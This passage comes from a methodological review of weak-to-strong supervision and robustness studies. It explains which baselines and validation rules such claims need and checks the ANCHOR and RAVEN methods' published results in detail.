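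Wrong labels can even reverse the relation between ID and OOD accuracy, and a student's labels are often wrong. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) used satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label, and added label noise with a probability of 50%. Among models that fitted every noisy label, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive without the noise, and weakly positive when models did not fit every label. The reversal may not carry over to students, because a supervisor's errors usually follow a pattern, unlike this random noise, and a student may not memorize them. Still, an experimenter should plot the plain students' ID and OOD accuracy before relying on any fitted line.

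The results of Le and colleagues show why. Their method, ANCHOR, is meant to keep a student close to its pretrained representations. Across the five Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 without ANCHOR, the correlation between accuracy on HelpSteer3 and on UltraFeedback is only 0.05, so there is no line against which to measure ANCHOR. These five are a poor set of baselines, though, since they include the small supervisor and two special methods. The best measure left is the extra gain under shift, which averaged about −0.2 points for ANCHOR, so a general improvement is enough to explain its average OOD gain.

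### More data or compute

More data of the same kind mostly moves a model along the line, so effective robustness already accounts for it. But in tests by Taori and colleagues, training on a more diverse data set was the only change that improved robustness to several natural shifts. If a method adds examples from a new hospital, the baseline needs those examples too. Otherwise, the gain may come from the data rather than the method.

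The amount of training data can also affect how useful a method looks. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares training methods on coloured digits, where colour is a misleading clue to the label. With 500 training examples, the best method scored 74.5% on OOD data and plain training scored 69.0%, a gap of 5.5 points. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 91.5% and 90.0%, a gap of 1.5 points. The extra data raised plain training's score by 21 points, far more than the method did at 500 examples.

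The number of weak labels also matters in weak-to-strong training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports an experiment on artificial data in which a student with 75 weak labels fitted them perfectly and did little better than its supervisor. With 2,000 labels, the student clearly beat the supervisor. With 20,000, it clearly beat the supervisor early in training and then got worse. A method that happens to stop at a good moment could look much better than plain training that ran too long, so it is best to compare them at several amounts of data and several lengths of training.

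ANCHOR needs about 14% more training time than plain training because it also runs the frozen copy of the model. The extra time is unlikely to explain its gains. When Le and colleagues stopped plain training early in one of the same experiments, the student improved, so training it 14% longer would probably not have helped.

The pretrained model can matter more than the training budget. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tests a method that gives the model each image's domain. The method raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small DINOv2 vision model, but only from 96.1% to 96.3% with a large one. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a method beat rival methods by two to four points on average when the pretrained network stayed frozen. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network and tested it on photographs, the method scored 95.0% and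 plain training scored 95.1%. This is only one test, and there was little left to gain because photographs resemble the network's pretraining data. But a gain over a deliberately limited baseline may vanish when the baseline gets the training a developer would use.

In a fair comparison, both students start from the same pretrained model and get the same inputs and the same budget for labels and computation. If the method requires the supervisor to label every scan twice, plain training should use either two labels per scan or twice as many scans. If the method uses 200 biopsies from machine B to decide which labels to trust, plain training should use those 200 biopsies as training data too.

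### More supervisors

Suppose five radiologists each label 80% of scans correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote is then correct about 94% of the time. A method that combines their labels could therefore produce a much better student than training on one radiologist's labels, even if it only takes a majority vote.

The first baseline should be a plain student trained on the majority vote or on the average of the supervisors' probabilities. The second should use only the best supervisor, chosen without target labels, because supervisors that are equally good on familiar data can differ greatly on unfamiliar data, and a vote may then do worse than the best of them. If the method beats both baselines, its gain probably comes from information about which supervisors to trust.

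Real supervisors share many of their mistakes. If all five radiologists misread the same speck on scans from machine B, no vote or weighting of their labels will correct the error. The report on such an experiment should therefore include how often the supervisors are wrong on the same cases.

The supervisors' training data also need to match. Five small models trained on separate fifths of the source data use as many gold labels in total as one model trained on all of it. Five models trained on five different hospitals use more varied data than one model trained on a single hospital, so the fair comparison is a single supervisor trained on data from all five.

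### Target labels used in tuning

Most methods have settings, such as penalty strength or the number of training steps. If someone chooses them by checking accuracy on the target data, the student has indirectly learned from target labels.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. Their benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image data sets, each made up of several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. A model trains on all the domains but one and is tested on the last. They gave plain training and eight special methods the same network and the same number of attempts, 20 random choices of settings each, and picked the best attempt by three different rules:

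| Rule for choosing settings | Plain training, average | Best other method, average | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Accuracy on a training domain left out of training | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy on labelled examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

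No method beat plain training by more than a point on average under any rule for choosing settings. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which one classifier works best in every domain. On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the relation between colour and label changes from one domain to the next, IRM beats plain training by almost 12 points when both are tuned on target labels, but has no lead when both are tuned by ordinary validation. Comparing IRM tuned on target labels with plain training tuned by ordinary validation would give a false gain of 18 points.

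Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that their plain training beat the best published results on several data sets. They credit a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that rival methods might benefit from these too. Later work also shows that the baseline matters. *What's in a Latent?* (2025) reports that ERM++, an improved version of plain training, beat the standard version by 4.2 points on PACS, one of the same data sets. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the SAGM method scores 86.4% on PACS and plain training 83.8%. Plain training already reached 85.7% in DomainBed, so much of SAGM's lead may depend on how the baseline was set up.

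Studies from 2025 and 2026 also report little gain over plain training, but their results are more mixed. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, write that no algorithm has shown a significant improvement over plain training. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the DomainBed comparison for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks with equal search budgets and chose settings without target labels. They call the gains of special methods marginal. That fits their results on judging sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6% and plain training 65.6%, but not their results on diagnosing motor faults, where the scores were 78.2% and 69.9%. They have stronger evidence that no method wins everywhere. The method MBCD was the best at recognizing kitchen activities from video and sound,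 five points ahead of plain training, but the worst of all at diagnosing faults.

For a supervision method, the rules on validation data depend on what the claim allows the developer to know:

| Validation data | Acceptable use |
|---|---|
| Gold labels on held-out source data | Choosing settings for every method |
| The supervisor's labels on held-out tuning data | Choosing settings for every method, though this can favour students that copy the supervisor's mistakes |
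| Gold labels on a separate shift set aside for development | Choosing settings, if the final score leaves that shift out |
| Unlabelled target data | Only if the claim allows it and every method gets the same data |
| Gold labels on tuning data | Only as extra supervision, which plain training must get too |
| Gold labels on target data | Only for a separate score, marked as such |

Unlabelled target data can improve results a great deal. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that a method that trains on a few unlabelled target images gained 38.9 points over plain training on Waterbirds, a data set of birds on misleading backgrounds. The fair baseline for such a method is another method that uses the same images.

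A small number of gold labels is safer for validation than unlabelled data, though those labels also count towards the budget. One way to validate on unlabelled data is to assume that models are accurate where they agree with each other. Yu and colleagues tested this on 29 data sets. The estimates ranked models almost perfectly on artificially corrupted photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but the correlation was −0.64 on Camelyon17, where choosing the model with the best estimate would tend to select a bad one. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes ways to combine a few gold labels with many model-made ones, and evaluates them by how many gold labels they need.

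Le and colleagues chose the strength of ANCHOR's penalty by validation on HelpSteer3, then kept it for every other data set and both model families. This avoids using target labels. However, they made three attempts with ANCHOR and used one fixed set of training settings for plain training in the main experiments, so the search budgets were not quite equal.

### Less training

ANCHOR is meant to protect what the student learned in pretraining, but anything that makes fine-tuning gentler might do the same. Le and colleagues therefore tried four simpler restraints on the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3:

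- **Early stopping** ends training when accuracy on held-out source data stops improving.
- **Weight interpolation** trains as usual and then keeps only part of the change in the weights, here 75%.
- **A smaller LoRA rank** halves the capacity of the added weights, from rank 16 to rank 8.
- **L2-SP** adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values. ANCHOR instead penalizes changes in the model's internal activations.

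The table shows each student's lead over the supervisor in percentage points:

| Training | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Weight interpolation | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Smaller LoRA rank | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| L2-SP | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every restraint improved on plain training on both target data sets, so part of ANCHOR's gain probably comes from gentler fine-tuning. L2-SP beat ANCHOR by 9.03 to 7.93 on UltraFeedback, but ANCHOR was four points better on Anthropic Helpful. Averaged over the two data sets, plain training beat the supervisor by 3.1 points, L2-SP by 6.6 and ANCHOR by 8.1. L2-SP, a standard penalty on the weights, therefore reproduces about 70% of ANCHOR's advantage over plain training here.

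The Qwen student, by contrast, fell even further behind its supervisor on HelpSteer3 with early stopping or the smaller LoRA rank than with plain training, and its scores on both target data sets also dropped. ANCHOR put it slightly ahead of the supervisor on HelpSteer3 and 4.7 points ahead on UltraFeedback, though it did worse than plain training on Anthropic Helpful. Less training therefore can't explain the improvement on UltraFeedback. Staying as close as possible to the pretrained model doesn't explain it either, because ANCHOR's strongest penalty kept the Llama student closest to that model but gave worse results than the weakest penalty.

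L2-SP is the most serious alternative, but Le and colleagues report it for only one of their 12 combinations of model family and source data, so it is still unclear whether ANCHOR is better than L2-SP in general.

### Better labels or better fine-tuning

A supervision method may also get credit for coping with weak labels when the labels were not the main problem. Splitting the student's shortfall on target data, as in the previous section, can show whether this happened.

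In Le and colleagues' experiments, weak labels accounted for only 1.15 points of the plainly trained students' average shortfall of 6.37 points. Most of the shortfall came from training on one data set's preferences and testing on another's, so it would also occur in ordinary reward modelling.

That conclusion applies to supervisors that label familiar data. It would be wrong for the AlexNet experiment described earlier, in which the supervisor classified only 9% of low-contrast photographs correctly.

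The gap due to weak labels was 1.15 points with plain training, 1.05 with the confidence loss, 2.83 with SEAM and 0.23 with ANCHOR. The ANCHOR figure compares a student trained with the ANCHOR penalty to a gold-label model trained without it. The penalty might help a model with gold labels just as much, so the smaller gap doesn't show that ANCHOR reduces the effect of the supervisor's mistakes. Four models would settle this: plain training and ANCHOR, each with weak and with gold labels. If ANCHOR added 0.92 points with both kinds of label, it would be a better way to fine-tune reward models in general, not specifically a remedy for weak supervision. The tables that Le and colleagues publish don't include a gold-label model trained with ANCHOR.

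### Chance and the number of attempts

A method may win because its random search happened to find good settings, and repeating only the final training run with new seeds won't reveal this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore repeated their entire study three times, with new settings, new starting weights and new splits of the data each time.

Trying many methods creates a similar problem. Suppose a team tests ten useless methods, and each measured gain has an independent standard error of one point. The best of the ten will appear to gain about 1.5 points on average.

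EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, published the kind of broad and mostly negative results that help to judge such a gain. Its researchers had a Qwen1.5 model with half a billion parameters supervise Llama 3 8B on 21 language data sets, not counting four that were too easy to be informative. The student beat its supervisor on all 21. Most attempts to improve on this failed:

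- Training a fresh student on the first student's labels brought no consistent gain.
- Two other changes to the training loss were not convincingly better than the standard loss. One rewarded confident predictions in a different way, and the other trained only on examples about which the student was unsure.
- Simple classifiers that read the student's internal activations did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training, whether they made the predictions, removed suspicious labels or replaced them.

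The one possible exception was the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which beat the standard loss on 16 of the 21 data sets. If the two losses were equally good, the confidence loss would have only about a 1.3% chance of winning on at least that many. But EleutherAI's tests also account for the size of each difference, and they gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. The confidence loss apparently had frequent small wins and fewer but larger losses. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the confidence loss helped most when the gap between the two models was largest, and the gap here is much smaller than that.

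All 21 tests were in-distribution, so they don't show whether any of these changes would help under a shift. The results still show how easily someone could pick three or four favourable data sets and report a success. Anyone who reports the best of several methods should say how many they tried and remeasure the best one's gain with new seeds and new test items.

### The comparison each claim needs

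| Claim | Rival explanation | Required comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The method makes the student more robust | The student is better everywhere | Plain students with a range of ID accuracies; the method must lie above their line and beat plain training on target data |
| The training method causes the gain | More data, more computation or a better pretrained model | Plain training with the same pretrained model, data and budget |
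| The method knows which supervisors to trust | Several supervisors are better than one | A plain student trained on the same supervisors' average or majority labels, and one trained on the best supervisor's |
| The method works without target labels | Its developers tuned it on them | The same validation data and number of attempts for every method, with no target labels |
| The method protects what the student learned in pretraining | Any gentler fine-tuning would do | Early stopping, weight interpolation, a smaller LoRA rank and L2-SP |
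| The method overcomes the supervisor's mistakes | It improves training with any labels | The method and plain training, each with weak and with gold labels |
| The gain would occur again | A lucky search, or the best of many attempts | A repeat of the whole search, then new seeds and test items for the winner |

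## A worked check of one published result: the RAVEN method

RAVEN (Robust AdaptiVe wEightiNg) is a useful method to check because Jeon and colleagues tested it on images, text and preferences. They reported in October 2025 that, under distribution shift, RAVEN improves performance gap recovered (PGR) over the best alternative by a relative 55% for images, 57% for text and 33% for preferences. The average gains in accuracy or win rate are roughly one to two percentage points.

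### How RAVEN works

When several supervisors label unfamiliar data, some cope better than others, but without gold labels nobody knows which. RAVEN adjusts how much each supervisor counts while the student is training:

1. Train several supervisors on gold-labelled source data. Most of the experiments use three, which differ mainly in their seeds. Each one labels the tuning data with probabilities.
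2. Find the tuning examples on which all the supervisors predict the same class. Train the student on these alone, with equal weight on every supervisor, for between 10% and 50% of the training time.
3. Continue with all the tuning data, and after each small batch update both the student and the supervisors' weights.

Let $q_i$ be supervisor $i$'s probabilities for an example, $\theta_i$ its weight and $p$ the student's probabilities. The weights add up to 1, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and the weighted average of the labels:

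$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \Bigl(\sum_i \theta_i\, q_i^k\Bigr) \log p^k = \sum_i \theta_i C_i, \qquad C_i = -\sum_k q_i^k \log p^k$$

Here $k$ runs over the classes. $C_i$ is small when supervisor $i$ agrees with the student, so lowering the loss moves weight towards the supervisors that agree most with the student. If three supervisors give a scan tumour probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and the student gives 0.7, the values of $C_i$ are 0.44, 0.53 and 1.03. An update with a step size of 0.1, far larger than any in the experiments, would change the weights from 0.33 each to 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29.

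This update doesn't depend on whether the scan shows a tumour. If it doesn't show one, the third supervisor was right but lost weight anyway. Jeon and colleagues' theoretical argument therefore has to assume that the supervisors' combined prediction usually matches the best supervisor's. Under that assumption, a student that starts by copying their combined prediction will agree most with the best supervisor. If two of three radiologists misread the same speck, the assumption fails and RAVEN will tend to favour the two who are wrong.

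The preference version needs a different loss. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains an assistant on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Write $L_c$ for the log of the factor by which training has raised the probability of the chosen response, and $L_r$ for the same quantity for the rejected one. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta L_c - \beta L_r)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a fixed setting. The supervisors only decide which response counts as chosen, so their weights don't appear in the loss and training can't adjust them. Jeon and colleagues' variant, DPO-R, brings them in:

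$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta_c L_c - \beta_r L_r), \qquad \beta_c = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_i \theta_i\,[r_i(y_c) - r_i(y_r)]\Bigr), \qquad \beta_r = 1-\beta_c$$

Each supervisor is now a reward model, and $r_i$ is the score that supervisor $i$ gives a response. If the supervisors assign the preference a probability of 90%, the chosen response counts nine times as much as the rejected one.

The argument about agreement doesn't carry over neatly to the DPO-R loss, so DPO-R needs its own evidence, though it may still work well. Since $\beta_r = 1-\beta_c$, the expression inside $\sigma$ equals $\beta_c(L_c+L_r) - L_r$. The update to the weights therefore depends on the sum of $L_c$ and $L_r$, while the student's preference depends on their difference. If training lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers the rejected one's more, the student has learned the preference, yet the update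 favours supervisors that are less confident in it.

### The ImageNet-C experiment

To show why weak-to-strong training needs a remedy, Jeon and colleagues had AlexNet label photographs degraded by each of 19 corruptions from ImageNet-C, then trained a DINO ResNet50 student on the labels. Plain training had a PGR of 74% on uncorrupted photographs, but the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 corruptions.

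The figure of 11 comes from averaging PGR over two versions of the experiment, which gave quite different results. PGR was negative on six corruptions when the supervisor was AlexNet as released, and on 14 when AlexNet had a newly trained final layer. On JPEG-compressed photographs, the new layer lowered AlexNet's accuracy by only two points, from 37.7% to 35.7%, but PGR fell from 9.6% to −4.4%. The supervisor's training evidently affects PGR a lot, even when the shift is the same. One of the 14 negative values looks like an error. For fog, the table gives a PGR of −2.75%, although the student was slightly more accurate than the supervisor (14.04% against 13.92%). With that sign corrected, the average would be negative on ten corruptions.

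Students that did worse than their supervisors trailed by less than two points. The students' small gains are more striking. On photographs with Gaussian noise, a reference model trained on gold labels reached 40%, while the supervisor and student both stayed near 5%.

RAVEN hardly changed this. In the version with new final layers, its student beat the supervisor on 17 of the 19 corruptions, but the margin was more than about one point on only two, the changes in colour saturation and brightness. When supervisors misclassify nine photographs in ten, there may be no good supervisor to find. So the experiment supports the claim that plain training can fail when the supervisor faces unfamiliar data, but it does little to show that RAVEN solves the problem.

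### The data splits and the choice of settings

RAVEN's main tests address the unfamiliar labelling claim. Only the supervisors face a shift in these tests, so the results can't show how the student would handle data unlike its own training data.

For the three image data sets and the Amazon reviews, the source data are the official training sets from WILDS. Jeon and colleagues took the rest from the official out-of-distribution validation sets, which they divided at random:

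| Data set | New to the supervisor | Tuning | Validation | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 32 cameras | 10,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Camelyon17 | One hospital, 10 slides | 24,400 | 3,500 | 7,000 |
| FMoW | Years 2013–2015 | 13,900 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Amazon-WILDS | 1,334 reviewers | 70,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

These sizes are calculated from Koh and colleagues' totals and rounded to the nearest hundred. The random split puts patches from the same slide in both the tuning and the target data, and probably does the same with photographs from the same burst. Koh and colleagues kept each burst together. They also left a familiar-hospital test set out of Camelyon17, arguing that in practice nobody would have labels for only a random sample of a slide's patches.

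The near-copies probably help the gold-label reference model most, because it trains on correct labels for them. It scored 94.8% on iWildCam, while Koh and colleagues' standard model scored 75.7% on familiar cameras on new days. The models and cameras differ, so the gap is only weak evidence of this. If the reference model's score is too high, every method's PGR is too low, but their ranking stays the same.

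Using the validation sets also made the Camelyon17 test easier. Koh and colleagues' standard model scored 84.9% on the validation hospital but only 70.3% on the test hospital. None of the RAVEN results come from the test hospital.

More seriously, Jeon and colleagues chose the settings for every method by validation loss but don't say whether they calculated that loss from gold labels or from the supervisors' labels. The comparison is consistent with the claim only if they used the supervisors' labels. Gold labels would have given each method 1,500 to 10,000 correct labels from the target distribution. A developer with 1,500 biopsy results from machine B could use them to check which radiologist was most accurate and wouldn't need RAVEN.

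RAVEN would also gain more than the other methods from gold-label validation, because it has more settings to tune. The published ranges for images allow 192 combinations of two learning rates, the length of the easy start and the length of training. A method that tuned only the student's learning rate and the length of training would have 16. A replication should tune all the methods on the supervisors' labels to measure how much of RAVEN's lead remains.

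### Images

The image experiments have the best controls. Three AlexNet models supervised a DINO ViT-B/8, a larger vision network. RAVEN and its main rival, which averages the supervisors' labels with equal weights, had the same number of supervisors. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten runs, together with versions of RAVEN that lack one of its parts:

| Model | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW | Average |
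|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.8 | 66.9 | 26.2 | 45.6 |
| Student, one supervisor | 46.8 | 67.8 | 25.7 | 46.8 |
| Student, three supervisors, equal weights | 49.6 | 72.2 | 27.5 | 49.8 |
| The same, starting with easy examples | 49.8 | 74.1 | 27.7 | 50.5 |
| Learned weights, without the easy start | 52.1 | 72.3 | 29.8 | 51.4 |
| RAVEN (easy start, then learned weights) | 52.8 | 73.7 | 29.5 | 52.0 |
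| Student of the best supervisor, picked with gold labels | 53.2 | 73.2 | 28.6 | 51.7 |
| Gold-label reference model | 94.8 | 97.9 | 59.7 | 84.1 |

The headline gain of 55% is the relative increase in mean PGR, from 10.39% with equal weights to 16.09% with RAVEN. RAVEN's lead in accuracy is 2.2 points, and both students remain more than 30 points below the reference model.

Some averages in the main results table don't match the rows above them. The table gives RAVEN's average accuracy as 51.54%, but its rows average 51.97%, the figure Jeon and colleagues print elsewhere. It gives 81.20% for the reference model, whose rows average 84.14%. For the rival method Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong, it gives an average PGR of 2.77%, but the rows average 5.12%. RAVEN's average PGR of 16.09% is correct only if its PGR on Camelyon17 was 21.95%, as in another table, rather than the 21.46% printed in this one.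 None of these errors changes the ranking of RAVEN and equal weighting, and the error in RAVEN's average accuracy understates its lead.

More than half of RAVEN's advantage over ordinary weak-to-strong training comes from averaging the labels of three supervisors, which adds 3.0 points. The rest of the method adds 2.2. Compared with an easy start followed by equal weights, the learned weights raise accuracy by 3.0 points on iWildCam and 1.7 on FMoW but lower it by 0.4 on Camelyon17.

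The published tables don't allow a proper test of whether RAVEN's 2.2-point lead over equal weighting is more than chance, because they give only separate averages and standard deviations, not the ten paired differences. If the ten runs were independent, the standard deviations would give a standard error of about 0.8 points for the average lead. But run 1 used supervisors 1, 2 and 3, run 2 used supervisors 2, 3 and 4, and so on. If differences between supervisors cause most of the variation, this overlap raises the standard error to about 1.3 points. However, RAVEN and equal weighting presumably used the same supervisors within each run, so the difference between them should vary less than these estimates suggest.

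There is reasonable evidence that RAVEN's gain comes from finding good supervisors. The supervisors' validation accuracies on familiar data were within about two points of each other, so they could not identify the best one. On the new cameras, the supervisors' accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.6 points. RAVEN usually gave the highest weight to the most accurate supervisor, and its student did about as well as one taught only by the best supervisor according to gold labels. However, RAVEN picked the wrong supervisor more often in groups of supervisors with larger differences in accuracy. On iWildCam, the standard deviation within a group averaged 7.1 points when RAVEN picked the best supervisor and 9.8 when it didn't. A wrong choice lowers accuracy most in groups like these, and Jeon and colleagues don't report how many there were.

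Supervisors that differ only in their seeds are a poor stand-in for people with different training, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore ran two tests with more varied supervisors. The closest rival on average in both was Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong, which also combines several supervisors:

| Supervisors | Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different architectures | Bayesian | 50.2 | 63.4 | 19.1 |
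| | RAVEN | 49.9 | 63.9 | 24.3 |
| Trained on different cameras, hospitals or years | Bayesian | 56.0 | 70.9 | 23.5 |
| | RAVEN | 56.0 | 71.5 | 26.0 |

For different architectures, Jeon and colleagues report an 81% improvement in PGR, but almost all of it comes from FMoW. On the other two data sets, the methods are within half a point of each other. For different training data, they report a 24% improvement, but their averages of 10.49% and 7.76% give 35%.

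RAVEN also beat the best rival method in all four additional combinations of image supervisor and student, by 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points of PGR. This consistency is mildly reassuring, though the leads are small and some combinations share a supervisor or student.

The in-distribution test used ImageNet, where RAVEN with three supervisors scored 67.9% and equal weighting scored 67.1%. This 0.8-point lead was smaller than the lead under shift, as one would expect of a method that exploits differences between supervisors. But ImageNet differs from the WILDS data sets in many other ways. A better control would train the supervisors on data from the same cameras, hospitals and years as the tuning data.

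Judging by the image tests, learned weights probably beat equal weights by a few points when similarly trained supervisors differ in how well they handle new cameras or later years. For a new hospital, the evidence favours the easy start over the learned weights, but it comes from only ten slides.

### Product reviews

For text, Jeon and colleagues averaged RAVEN's improvement over the best rival in each of five tests. The result is 57% in PGR and about 0.9 points in accuracy. The five tests combine two very different data sets, so the average is not very informative. Three of them use Amazon reviews, with these accuracies:

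| Supervisor and student | Setting | Supervisor | One supervisor | Equal weights | RAVEN | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and 8B | OOD | 68.2 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| | ID | 69.7 | 70.2 | 70.3 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| Qwen 0.5B and 7B | OOD | 66.3 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| | ID | 67.7 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Qwen 0.5B and 14B | OOD | 66.3 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.7 |

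With the two smaller students, RAVEN led equal weighting by at least about 2.5 points on reviews from new people, and by less than half a point on reviews from familiar people. The standard deviations over three runs were at most 0.24 points for these methods, and the target data contain about 20,000 reviews, so the lead under shift is very unlikely to be noise. At first sight, this is the pattern a robust method should produce.

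The two settings also differ in the amount of tuning data. The students in the OOD tests had about 70,000 reviews for tuning, while the familiar-reviewer set that replaced those reviews has at most 46,950. Jeon and colleagues say the extra data help explain why PGR was higher in the OOD tests. RAVEN may just make better use of a larger tuning set. Cutting the OOD tuning data to the same size would be an easy way to test this.

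The usual explanation for RAVEN's gains, that it chooses the best supervisor, also fits these results badly. The supervisors' accuracy under shift had a standard deviation of 0.02 points for Llama and 0.06 for Qwen, compared with 6.6 for the image models on new cameras. If those figures reflect the differences between individual supervisors, choosing the best one could not have added 2.5 points. The easy start or the larger search for settings may have helped. Jeon and colleagues removed parts of RAVEN only in the image experiments, so the source of its largest and clearest gain is unknown.

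The gain is also much smaller with the largest student. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.3% with RAVEN and 71.0% with plain training on one supervisor's labels, a lead of 0.4 points before rounding. A lead that shrinks as the student grows is a bad sign, but this result comes from a single pair of models. In four other text combinations, RAVEN led the best rival by 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points of PGR, and the size of the lead had no simple relation to the student's size.

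With these students and reviews, the full RAVEN procedure did better than averaging in the Amazon tests, but the tests don't show that it did so by recognizing trustworthy supervisors.

### Medical questions

The other text tests move from MedMCQA's Indian exam questions to MedQA's American ones. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised two versions of Meditron, a language model with extra pretraining on medical text.

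| Model | Meditron-7B | Meditron-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| Student, equal weights | 25.7% | 26.1% |
| Student, one supervisor | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| Student, RAVEN | 26.5% | 27.7% |
| Gold-label reference model | 27.6% | 36.4% |

RAVEN's PGR with the smaller student is about 42%, which is less impressive than it looks because the supervisor and the reference model are both barely better than guessing. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MedQA, gives each question four options, so guessing would score 25%.

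Jeon and colleagues don't state how many test questions they used. If they used all 1,273 official English test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. RAVEN's gain over the supervisor is 0.8 points, or about ten questions, and its lead over plain training is about six questions. The gap in PGR's denominator is only 1.9 points, with a standard error of around 1.7 if the two scores are independent, so PGR means little here.

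The reference models also fall far short of what Meditron can do. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023) reports that after fine-tuning on MedQA's training questions, the smaller model scored 52.0% on the four-option test and the larger one 65.4%. Even without fine-tuning, the smaller model scored 37.4% with three solved examples in its prompt, about ten points above Jeon and colleagues' gold-label reference model. Perhaps Jeon and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of a frozen network, as they did for images, or the training didn't work well. Either way, a student that recovers 42% of this gap has recovered very little of the model's medical knowledge.

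The larger student's gap of 10.7 points is big enough to make PGR usable, but RAVEN beats plain training by only 0.16 points, or two questions. These two tests provide no real evidence for or against RAVEN. A useful rerun would start with a supervisor that clearly beats guessing and a reference model that scores close to the published 52%.

### Preferences

In the main preference test, three small reward models learned from helpfulness comparisons and then labelled harmlessness comparisons for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen assistant. Both sets come from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection. In the other shifted test, the reward models learned which summaries people prefer and labelled pairs from a data set meant to make responses sound more human. GPT-4o compared the resulting assistants' answers with a baseline's, and the score is the share that the assistant won:

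| Source and tuning data | Supervisor | One supervisor | Equal weights | Bayesian | RAVEN | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 59.82 | 61.38 | 62.73 | 61.41 | 64.04 | 66.98 |
| Summaries, then human-like responses | 57.50 | 67.86 | 68.09 | 68.18 | 70.37 | 83.00 |
| Harmlessness throughout (ID) | 59.82 | 61.49 | 61.43 | 62.83 | 63.60 | 66.98 |

RAVEN came first each time. In the main test, it won 64.04% of comparisons and the equally weighted student won 62.73%, a difference of 1.31 points, or about 13 of the 1,000 target examples. The standard error of one such win rate is about 1.5 points, and the results were published without standard deviations. The two students answered the same prompts, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the lead could easily be due to chance.

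The first row also combines a change of inputs with the change of labelling rule described earlier. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes the HH-RLHF data, workers in the helpfulness task asked for assistance and picked the more helpful response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from there. The second data set therefore has different requests and conversations that have already gone wrong.

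The labels are also noisy. On a sample drawn from both kinds of data, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. The reference assistant learned from these labels, so its 66.98% is weak evidence of how harmless the assistant could become.

Another problem is that the supervisor has the same score, 59.82, in the first and third rows. It should have been trained on helpfulness data in one and harmlessness data in the other, so two separate measurements would be unlikely to agree to two decimal places. The reference scores are also identical, although the shifted test had three times as much tuning data. Jeon and colleagues may have measured each model once and used the result in both rows. If the true ID supervisor score were 62, for example, RAVEN's PGR in that row would be 32% instead of the reported 53%, though the students' win rates would not change.

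Those win rates show little sign that the shift did any harm. With one supervisor, the student won 61.38% of comparisons when the supervisor had been trained on helpfulness data and 61.49% when it had been trained on harmlessness data. The extra tuning data may have made up for worse labels. The labels may also have mattered little, with some of the improvement coming from training on these pairs regardless of how they were labeled. Training a student on randomly assigned preferences would measure how much. RAVEN's lead over equal weighting was larger without the shift (2.17 points) than with it (1.31 points).

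GPT-4o also makes errors as a judge. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 language models as judges. Excluding ties, GPT-4o agreed with people on 83.2% of the pairs in MT-Bench, a set of chat responses. On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, it was right on 66.7%. It slightly favoured one position, but Jeon and colleagues randomized the order of responses, so this bias should not favour either method. If its remaining errors were random, RAVEN's true lead would be two to four points instead of the measured 1.3.

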